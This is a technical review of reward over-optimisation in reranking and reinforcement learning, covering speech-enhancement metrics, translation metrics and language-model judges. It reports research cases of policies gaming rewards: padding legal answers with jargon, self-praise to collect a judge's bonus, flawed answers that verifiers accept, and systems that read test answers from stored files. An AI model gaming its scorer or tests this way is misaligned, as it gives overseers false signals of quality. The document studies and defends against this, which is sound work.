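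In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise the KL divergence from the original generator to keep outputs close to those the scorer was trained on. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. By occasionally producing an output that the scorer enormously overrates, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average rating with almost no KL divergence from the original and hardly any change in average quality.

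Best-of-n can't do this, because it makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed ratings, the average rating under best-of-n grows only as a power of $\log n$. That rules out the extreme failure, but quality can still fall back to the generator's average. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the chance that best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the generator writes one and on the number of draws.

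Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make a rare behaviour normal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written reward rather than a trained scorer. It rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Answers grew until they filled the 256-token limit, and most stopped before stating a yes or no.

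Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to rate 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the ratings looked roughly normally distributed. A search algorithm then found some strings that Starling rated highly, but the Llama model would write such a string with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so no practical amount of sampling would produce one.

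Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that best-of-n improves quality, because errors can depend on quality. Gui and colleagues proved that even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice if the errors vary most for bad outputs. In one simulation of this kind, quality fell although the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where quality falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, the reverse of the usual rule.

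### Tasks with right and wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can establish whether an answer is right, so researchers can look at the scorer's ratings of right and wrong answers separately. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-rated right answer and the highest-rated wrong one. Suppose that both sets of ratings are normal, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, reranking helps at first and later does harm. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

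$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_r - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_r)^2}\right)$$

This crossover is extremely sensitive to the spread of the ratings. Let the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_r$ be 1. If $\sigma_w$ is 1.25, wrong answers catch up at about 3,000 candidates, but if it is 1.5, they catch up at about 7. The scorer's accuracy at telling a right answer from a wrong one is almost the same in both cases, at 73% and 71%. That accuracy determines whether two candidates are better than one, but it says little about a thousand. (The formula is only a rough guide at small $n$, and it ignores how often the generator is right.)

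Yano and colleagues used six reward models to rate 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Right answers had higher average ratings, but the ratings of wrong answers often varied more, the combination that leads to over-optimisation. Accuracy rose with $n$ in some settings but levelled off or fell in others.

Gui and colleagues found that failures were rarer. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the top-rated eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, reranking reduced accuracy from the start, and the losses reached 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of the three had 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can fail in this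 way too.

Another of the three was Starling 7B, apparently the same model whose ratings had looked roughly normal to Kwa and colleagues. Across the 65 combinations, the overall shape of the ratings also predicted failure poorly. A scorer's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted failures nearly as well as a measure of the top of the list, so this standard test is more useful in practice than the theory suggests.

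The number of candidates may explain much of the disagreement about how common failures are, since 32 answers are too few to reveal a fault that occurs in one output in a thousand. In a separate mathematics test with 256 answers per problem, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy when the reward models received both the question and the answer. When one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, received only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6 points at 256. The change in input format, rather than the missing question, may have caused this drop, because there was no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question.

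When a developer reranks candidates from a fixed generator, labelled candidates show where quality peaks within the tested range. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite set of candidates can rule out a decline beyond that range. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. For reranking with a fixed generator, their argument holds only beyond the tested range.

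## How over-optimisation shows, and how to test for it

A rising score can mean that the outputs have improved or that the generator has found a mistake in the scoring. A developer can tell these apart by comparing average ratings before and after optimisation. With $\Delta$ for the change in each average, the two gaps from the first section give

$$\Delta S - \Delta Q = (\Delta S - \Delta M) + (\Delta M - \Delta Q)$$

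The left side is the part of the scorer's gain that brings no gain in quality. It comes from growing scorer error, growing metric error or both, and each has its own sign:

| What the generator exploits | Scorer's rating | Metric's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Scorer error | Rises | Flat or falls | Usually flat or falls |
| Metric error | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |

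A developer can tell which row applies by running the metric on the optimised outputs and collecting human ratings of them, or at least scores from a measure that makes different mistakes from the metric.

The warning sign of over-optimisation is that the scorer's rating keeps rising after the metric's has levelled off or started to fall. A gap between the two is not alarming on its own, because harmless noise also makes the metric's rating rise more slowly than the scorer's.

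### Scorer error in speech enhancement

The clearest early example comes from speech enhancement, the removal of background noise from recordings. The usual metric, PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), compares the cleaned recording with a noise-free original and predicts the score listeners would give. The International Telecommunication Union standardised PESQ for telephone systems in 2001 and replaced it with POLQA in 2011, but researchers still rely on PESQ. Because it is not fully differentiable, they have often trained a network to imitate it.

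In *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) trained a network called Quality-Net on noisy recordings and on recordings that an enhancement model had already cleaned. They then froze Quality-Net and adjusted an enhancement model to raise the PESQ that Quality-Net predicted. Ordinary gradient descent works here because the enhancement model outputs continuous numbers rather than discrete words, which would block the gradient.

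At first, PESQ rose from 2.467 to 2.569 on one test set and from 2.529 to 2.713 on another, and 15 listeners significantly preferred the result to the model's earlier output. But the gradient improved PESQ only for the first few updates. With further training, Quality-Net's predicted score kept rising while the true PESQ fell.

Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to Quality-Net never having been trained on speech from the updated model. They compare it to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong output. Quality-Net received the noise-free original, just as PESQ does, so missing information can't be the cause. A scorer can therefore fail in this way even when it receives all the metric's inputs.

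Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, add that such a network may match the metric only in the region of outputs it has learned from, so their method keeps retraining the network. Their results also show that a gain can be limited to the metric being optimised. When they trained a model towards STOI, a measure of speech intelligibility, STOI rose from 0.753 to 0.768 but PESQ fell slightly, from 2.033 to 2.025.

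Retraining doesn't guarantee that the scorer works on new kinds of recordings. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, trained an enhancement model with and without a scorer of the MetricGAN type. They tested both versions on the kind of recordings used in training and on a harder, unfamiliar set:

| Recordings | PESQ, familiar set | Scorer's estimate | PESQ, new set | Scorer's estimate |
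|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy originals | 1.97 | 2.45 | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| Cleaned, trained without the scorer | 3.35 | 3.26 | 2.21 | 1.78 |
| Cleaned, trained with the scorer | 3.42 | 3.34 | 2.16 | 1.75 |

On the new set, cleaning the recordings improved PESQ by 0.97 points, but the scorer's estimate rose by only 0.17. Training with the scorer also left PESQ lower on this set than training without it. Unlike in the Quality-Net failure, the scorer's rating was lower too. The enhancement model had apparently learned improvements that didn't carry over to new recordings. A developer who tested only on familiar recordings would have found a small gain from training with the scorer.

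### Metric error in speech enhancement

To find out how far PESQ itself can mislead, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained an enhancement model on a differentiable version of PESQ and nothing else:

| Recordings | PESQ | POLQA |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy originals | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| Cleaned by a model trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Cleaned by the model trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 |

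The model trained on PESQ scored 3.82 on that metric, which would have counted as state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten recordings from each system, it came last, below the untreated noisy audio. It had added high-pitched artefacts that PESQ doesn't penalise.

In another version, the researchers rewarded the model for distorting the signal while keeping PESQ high, and it learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. Adding such a click to the noisy originals, without cleaning them, raised PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46. PESQ begins by matching the loudness of the two recordings, and the click disrupted that step so much that the later steps failed to detect much of the noise. A more robust loudness estimate closes this loophole, but a different loophole caused the first model's artefacts.

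Another experiment shows both signs at once. De Oliveira and colleagues took six noisy recordings and adjusted every audio sample directly to raise the recordings' scores on the differentiable version of PESQ. That version serves as the scorer here, although programmers wrote it by hand.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable version of PESQ | 1.89 | 4.40 | +2.51 |
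| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 | +1.85 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 | −0.73 |

The imitation's score rose 0.66 points more than the PESQ score, so the scorer's error grew by that amount. The PESQ score rose 2.58 points more than the POLQA score. If POLQA is a fair guide to quality on these files, about four-fifths of the total gap between the imitation and POLQA is error in PESQ itself. On some recordings, the PESQ score eventually fell while the imitation's score was still improving, as with Quality-Net.

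Developers usually combine PESQ with other training objectives, so de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models with no weight, a medium weight or a high weight on PESQ. Twelve audio experts compared pairs of recordings from a familiar and an unfamiliar test set without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives the metric scores on the unfamiliar set and each model's overall strength in the listening test. A model's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two models' strengths.

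| Weight of PESQ in training | PESQ | COVL | POLQA | Strength with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 2.33 | 2.98 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 2.26 | 2.84 | 3.13 | 0.371 |
| High | 2.32 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 0.095 |

As PESQ is given more weight in training, the model's PESQ score rises but listeners like its output less. Listeners would choose the model trained without PESQ over the medium-weight model about 59% of the time, and over the high-weight model about 85% of the time. On the familiar recordings alone, the model without PESQ and the medium-weight model were close.

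COVL, a widely reported measure of overall quality, rises with PESQ, but this adds little independent evidence of a gain because COVL is a weighted sum that includes PESQ. In these data, PESQ accounts for 91% of COVL's variation. POLQA is more independent and correctly ranks the high-weight model last, but it still scores the medium version above the one listeners preferred.

These results seem to contradict the 2019 listening tests, where people preferred speech tuned to PESQ. The earlier baselines were weaker, and Quality-Net's gains came from brief training. Optimising PESQ a little may help a poor model, and optimising it more may harm a good one, but neither study tested this.

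### Metric error in translation

Translation systems often use a metric to choose among candidates when no reference is available. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding does this by using the other candidates as stand-ins for the reference. It returns the translation with the best average rating against all $n$ samples:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} M(y, y')$$

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested how such choices affect evaluation. They sampled 128 translations of each source sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, across 14 language pairs, and used different metrics to choose among them. They scored candidates directly with CometKiwi23, which needs no reference, and used MBR decoding with the other metrics in this table. MetricX is an error score, so lower is better.

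| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 18.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 19.9 |

Each of the three neural metrics scores its own choices highest, and all three also score each other's choices above ordinary decoding. Human raters, who marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, did not confirm this apparent improvement. Choosing by a single neural metric was not generally better than ordinary decoding, and it was significantly worse in four combinations of metric and language pair.

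BLEU was misleading in the other direction. It fell by 6.5 to 8.3 points, although people saw no general decline of that kind.

The chosen translations tended to be more fluent and less accurate. For Chinese user reviews translated into English, choosing by MetricX reduced the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example from the study, the source says a seller has not shipped an item yet, but the translation with the best MetricX rating says the item is out of stock.

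Caution is warranted because only one person rated each translation, and because earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics once helped mainly with fluency and style, which modern language models already handle well, so the harm from metric error now outweighs the benefit.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examines the distortion in individual sentences. It compares two ways of improving on a translation model with 7 billion parameters. One uses the 70-billion-parameter version, with no selection by a metric. The other uses COMET-22 to select from 20 candidates produced by the smaller model. On English–Chinese, COMET and ChrF agreed on whether a sentence had improved or worsened in more than 70% of cases for the larger model, and in about 63% when COMET was used for selection.

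Averages over a test set hide this, because most sentences behave normally. But among translations whose ChrF had not changed, COMET had risen by almost 2 points. Without tuning, a difference of that size would mean people prefer the better-rated system about 95% of the time. COMET's ratings also rose in this way, though less, when the related metric BLEURT was used to choose the translations.

Selecting outputs with a language-model judge has a similar effect. Using the 7-billion-parameter judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations raised its average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Using a metric to filter training data caused milder problems. Each metric still favoured the model trained on data selected with that metric, but filtering improved scores on most metrics.

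The same bias has affected public competitions. At WMT24, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in automatic rankings for all 11 language pairs but not in the human evaluation. The WMT25 results described in the first section fit this pattern, since COMET-22 matched human judgements more closely once the analysis left out systems likely to have tuned on metrics.

### Exploits of language-model judges

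When developers train directly on a language-model judge's grades, the judge is the metric, so its flaws count as metric error. These flaws are hard to study because nobody knows an answer's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known flaw. Their reward is an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 whenever an answer has some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. They then use the ordinary score as the measure of quality.

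They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on each combination of two tasks and four such features. In six of the eight, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the full reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for training to reinforce it.

Some features took over much sooner than others. A warm tone took about 68 steps on health questions, while self-praise took 460. Features that already tended to occur in good answers spread sooner, because training reinforced them along with the good answers.

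Exploiting the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's score on an independent instruction-following benchmark. The policy scored 23.7 after training on instruction-following with the bonus, compared with 33.3 after training without it. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another language model, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a second judge may reward the same flaw as the first.

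*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar case from commercial use. A program repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a contract-checking system to improve its grades from an LLM judge. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt led the system to fill them with phrases the judge tended to reward, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses.

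The mistake can also be in the software around a judge. In another of Wahi's cases, the rewriting program deleted a judge's entire scoring rubric. The evaluation software could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

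### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Many judges accept certain worthless answers as correct, and researchers have published lists of them. Such a list doesn't tell a developer which flaw will matter in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that it depends on both the judge and the policy, since training can only reinforce an answer that the policy produces and the judge accepts. They define a flaw's *exposure* as

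$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs per training step, $p$ is the share of the policy's outputs that have the flaw, and $a$ is how often the judge accepts them. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards to expect in each step at the start of training.

Two of their runs with the same judge show why both factors matter. Each step used 256 outputs.

| Run | Flaw | Share of outputs | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Result |
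|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited from step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited from step 60 |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

Exposure gives the right answer in both runs. In run 1, the judge accepts flaw B more often than flaw A, but the policy rarely produces B. In run 2, the policy produces flaw C more often than B, but the judge usually rejects C.

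The full study used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, integer-answer mathematics problems and 14 known kinds of worthless answer. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted each kind on 471 problems. To control how often the policy produced these flawed answers, they mixed them into its earlier fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, rotating the shares so that every flaw had each share once. They then trained the policy for 300 steps of GRPO with the judge as the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker tracked which answers were correct. A flaw counted as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

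The 36 main runs used seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The flaw with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in 6, and the flaw with the largest share of the policy's outputs in 2. In 5 runs, the first flaw exploited ranked highest on neither of these two measures.

Six further runs, including the two in the table, tested exposure more strictly. Each run added only two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the correct flaw in all six runs, and each exploit began within the predicted range of steps.

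Timing is predictable because exploitation seems to take a roughly constant number of undeserved rewards. In the main runs, a flaw had collected between 234 and 804 of them before it took hold. The fitted formula is approximately

$$\text{step} \approx \frac{280}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

An exposure of 2 gives about 140 steps, and an exposure of 4 gives about 70. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

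An accuracy test can miss whether a policy will exploit a verifier. In one comparison, a verifier fine-tuned to check answers had an accuracy of 0.979, against 0.933 for its base model. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the base model in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted answers with one flaw on 63% of problems and answers with another on 61%, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. The accuracy test missed this because it used the policy's ordinary answers, which hardly ever contain these flaws. Accuracy isn't always misleading, though. Another judge had an accuracy of 0.985 and rejected nearly all the flawed answers, and the policy never exploited it.

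The difficulty of the problems mattered as much as the judge. All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems that it solved five to seven times. GRPO's group baseline explains the direction of this difference. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

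$A$ is 1.9 at $q = 0.2$, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.7 at $q = 0.64$, which is typical of the easy ones. An undeserved reward stands out more when honest answers usually fail, so it changes the policy more.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, another flaw became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group have the first flaw, the group's average rises to that flaw's acceptance rate, so only an answer with a higher rate can still gain.

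In each of four repeat runs, the researchers used a rule to block one flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would take over in three of the runs, while acceptance rate predicted none correctly. When the researchers blocked the flaw that had originally come first, another took over only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had. In the run where exposure's prediction was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted flaw on 30% of problems but also accepted 26% of ordinary outputs, so the flaw had almost no advantage.

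These results come from a single small policy in which the researchers had planted flaws. Before the flaws were planted, the policy produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and three runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. At that rate, the timing formula gives more than 10,000 steps before the first exploit, but this extrapolates far beyond the range tested. The audit also covers only flaws that somebody has already described.

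### A test plan

The checks below start before optimisation and end with the decision about how much of it to use.

1. **Test the scorer or judge on cases that played no part in tuning it.** Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until it gave the reference score for 80% of 15 software directories. With the same prompt, agreement on all 54 directories was 51.9%. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only about 41% of the other 39. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since engineers had scored the 15 tuning cases while another model had scored the rest. Fifteen cases are also very few, and chance alone could move the figure by 20 points.

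2. **Audit exposure before training.** Sample several thousand outputs from the policy, count known flaws, and measure how often the judge accepts each one. If a flaw never appears in $n$ samples, its share of outputs is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 4,000 samples and 256 outputs per step, its exposure is then at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest level at which Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in the main runs. Use the hardest training problems for this audit. It also helps to add a test case that no honest answer can pass. In one of Wahi's tests, systems had been reading the answers from stored files, and passing such a case gave them away. Their score fell from 100% to 68.1% once they lost access to the files.

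3. **Compare the scorer with the metric on optimised outputs.** Accuracy on the original generator's outputs can't reveal the Quality-Net failure, so take outputs from the latest version of the generator. For reranking, use the candidates that the scorer picked. At the invented price of $0.002 per call from the earlier cost example, rating 500 outputs with the judge costs $1, so a developer can afford to repeat this throughout training. If the scorer's average is still rising and the metric's is not, the generator is exploiting scorer error.

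4. **Add a metric from another family, and keep it out of training.** A different name is not enough, as COVL and the neural translation metrics showed. Safety judges share mistakes too. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, found that the commercial judge Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. If its errors were independent of those of another safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, the two would have shared about 3 of these misses. They shared 15. A metric that really differs is better as an alarm than as a replacement. In comparisons involving the WMT24 system tuned on COMET, ChrF agreed with people much less than COMET did, at 0.596 against 0.828 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

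Pombal and colleagues propose combining several metrics. They train a regression model on systems that were not tuned on COMET to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, then use it to predict a corrected COMET score for the tuned system. In the main test, overall agreement with people stayed at 0.828, and agreement among the strongest systems rose only from 0.678 to 0.685. The best variant reached 0.866, but they identified it on the same test data.

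5. **Collect human ratings of a random sample.** Raters should compare outputs from before and after optimisation without knowing which is which. If people prefer the new output 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a preference of 55%, the number is about 780, not counting ties. It is worth rating a second sample, made up of outputs on which the metrics disagree most, because that is where exploited errors are likely to be. Those ratings help to identify the fault, but only the random sample can show whether quality improved on average.

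6. **Plot quality against the strength of optimisation.** The horizontal axis can be the number of candidates, the number of training steps or the distance from the original generator. Doubling the number of candidates or steps from one point to the next covers a wide range with few measurements. Put the scorer, the metric, the independent metric and the human ratings on the same plot, and choose a setting before the most trustworthy of them starts to fall. A single measurement at the end can't distinguish a generator that never improved from one that improved and then got worse.

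Another useful check is to track how common a suspicious feature is among the highest-rated outputs. Wang and colleagues date the start of an exploit to the point where the feature has become common in those outputs and the full reward has diverged from the ordinary score. For rare but serious faults, it helps to plot both the number that the judge misses and their share of all remaining faults. When Lee, Moon and colleagues trained policies with Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harmful output that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs. In most of them, its share of the remaining harm rose, because training removed harm faster when Jev detected it. The share alone would have suggested that the policies were learning to evade the judge. When the researchers rounded Jev's probability to a yes-or-no reward, the amount of harmful output that Jev confidently passed rose in both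 runs.

The plan needs repeating when a judge's supplier releases a new version. For Jev, rerunning the offline checks on 4,324 labelled items cost $0.14. The new version had nearly the same weakness, with 29 confident misses instead of 30. Checking only its average accuracy would not have revealed this.

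## Limiting over-optimisation

The table lists safeguards that can keep a generator from exploiting errors in its scorer or metric, roughly in the order a developer would try them.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates, early stopping or a KL penalty | Both | Some of the possible gain |
| Blending the scorer with the generator's probability | Mostly scorer error | Almost none |
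| Relabelling new outputs and retraining the scorer | Scorer error | More metric calls and training |
| Several scorers or metrics | Errors they don't share | One more model to run for each |
| Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge | Scorer error | A share of the judge's price |
| Gradient regularisation | Both, if the error is a narrow peak | About 1% more training time |

### Less optimisation

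Using fewer candidates saves compute and lowers the chance that one of them is badly overrated, but it gives up any gain from a larger set. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) measured that loss in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* by using CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations and grading the choices with other metrics. These are the English–Chinese results for a generator with 7 billion parameters. Remedy is another neural metric, and lower MetricX scores are better.

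| Candidates | MetricX | XCOMET | Remedy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 73.62 | 64.59 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 2.52 | 77.00 | 66.60 | 35.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.31 | 79.12 | 67.01 | 35.4 |

On the three neural metrics, using eight candidates gave 61% to 83% of the gain from using 1,024. A developer who is unsure of the scorer therefore loses fairly little by stopping at eight.

The large set still improved translations overall. Four bilingual raters scored English–Japanese translations of 50 passages, and the same generator's average score rose from 44.7 with one candidate to 67.4 with 1,024. For a generator with 72 billion parameters, the average rose only from 69.4 to 74.6, which fits the suggestion by Kovacs and colleagues that metrics help less as generators improve. The raters did not score any set sizes in between, so quality may have peaked well before 1,024.

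Early stopping limits over-optimisation during training. It requires frequent checks with a measure more trustworthy than the reward, and it can only return the best version of the model that training produced. If the policy begins to exploit a flaw in the reward before it has learned much, that version may be barely better than the starting model.

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average rating minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original generator $P_0$, and the best possible policy is

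$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{S(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the scorer overrates one of two equally good outputs by 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, that output's probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the factor is only 2.7. But an output that really is better by 0.3 gets the same factor, so the penalty slows useful learning as much as exploitation of the scorer's errors.

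The penalty can lower performance considerably when the reward is reliable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The reward came from a program that checks the answer and its format. A model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. For a model three times as large, the penalty lowered accuracy by only half a point. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail to protect quality when errors are heavy-tailed.

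### Blending the scorer with the generator's probability

Reranking has a close relative of the KL penalty. Under the formula above, the most likely output is the one with the highest $\log P_0 + S/\beta$, so adding the generator's log probability to the scorer's rating has a similar effect. Vassertail and Levy do this in the hybrid version of BLEUR, which picks the candidate with the highest

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|y|}\,\log P_0(y \mid x) + \alpha \log q(y)$$

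Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $q$ is the predicted BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a sound translation might have an average log probability of −0.5 per token and a predicted BLEU of 0.50, while an odd one has an average of −2.0 and a predicted BLEU of 0.60. The scorer alone would choose the odd translation, but the blend chooses the sound one unless $\alpha$ is above 0.89.

Vassertail and Levy chose $\alpha$ on development data. In the earlier comparison, blending added 0.04 to 0.18 BLEU to BLEUR's scores. The hybrid also needed less training data, only a few candidates per source sentence, to beat the generator's own ranking. DrNMT uses blending by default, with weights tuned on validation data. Lee and colleagues did not ablate it, so its contribution to DrNMT is unclear.

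The generator already computes these probabilities as it writes, so blending adds almost no computation unless a commercial supplier withholds them. Blending protects against strange outputs that the scorer overrates. It doesn't help with mistakes to which the generator assigns high probability, such as a fluent translation that leaves out a clause. Because developers tune the weights to raise BLEU, blending isn't especially likely to correct BLEU's own mistakes either.

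### Relabelling and retraining

To keep the scorer from going stale, MetricGAN, the speech-enhancement method by Fu and colleagues, retrains it in alternation with the enhancement model. With $G$ for the enhancement model, $D$ for the scorer and $M$ for the metric, scaled so that 1 is perfect, each round has three steps:

1. $G$ cleans a batch of noisy recordings $x$.
2. The metric rates the results against the noise-free originals $y$, and $D$ learns these ratings by minimising $(D(G(x), y) - M(G(x), y))^2 + (D(y, y) - 1)^2$.
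3. $G$ trains to bring the scorer's prediction up to 1, by minimising $(D(G(x), y) - 1)^2$.

The metric only has to supply numbers in the second step, so it needs no gradient.

An invented example shows which error this removes. Suppose the generator has a single parameter $w$, which starts at 0. Its quality is $-(w-1)^2$, and the metric's rating is $-(w-2)^2$. The scorer is $4w - 4$, the straight line that matches the metric's value and slope at $w = 0$.

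| $w$ | Frozen scorer | Metric | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | −4 |

With the frozen scorer, $w$ grows without limit because the line always rises. If the developer refits the line after every small step, its slope reaches zero at $w = 2$ and training stops there. The scorer now agrees with the metric, but quality has returned to its starting value of −1 after peaking at $w = 1$. Relabelling can't prevent this because the scorer's loss doesn't include quality, so a more accurate scorer only moves the generator more reliably to the metric's maximum.

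In Fu and colleagues' original tests, MetricGAN reached a PESQ score of 2.133, compared with 2.033 for ordinary training. A policy-gradient method that used PESQ directly as the reward reached 2.098 and slightly lowered intelligibility. Imitation therefore did better in these tests, but the policy-gradient method was very sensitive to its settings and might improve with more tuning.

A scorer trained only on the newest outputs forgets how the metric rated earlier ones. In MetricGAN+, an improved version of MetricGAN, Fu and colleagues store old outputs with their true ratings and retrain the scorer on a random share of them each round. PESQ was 2.82 without the store, 3.02 with a 10% share and 3.05 with 20%, and a 30% share brought no further gain. Reusing stored ratings requires no new metric calls, but training slows down as the store grows. Developers can also use the alternating method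 to fine-tune a model that has already finished ordinary training, as in *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing* (2020).

The 2026 listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues gives some evidence that metric error remains after this relabelling. The experts also compared versions of the enhancement model trained with and without a MetricGAN-type scorer, and overall they preferred the one trained without it ($p = 0.03$). On familiar recordings their preferences were close to even, so the small gain in PESQ there brought no clear benefit. They favoured the version without the scorer more strongly on unfamiliar recordings, but training with the scorer had lowered PESQ on those, so poor generalisation rather than metric error could explain that part of the result.

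With a language-model judge, relabelling can cost more than using the judge live, as the earlier price example showed. But frequent rounds of relabelling may be unnecessary, since Aggarwal and colleagues got their best result with a single round before reinforcement learning.

### Several scorers or metrics

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors that they make independently. If each of $k$ scorers has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the average has error variance

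$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, four scorers reduce the variance by 37.5%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. A stricter rule uses the lowest rating, so an output needs a high rating from every scorer. This protects better against one scorer's flaw, but it also rejects good outputs that a single scorer underrates. Neither rule helps with a flaw that all the scorers share.

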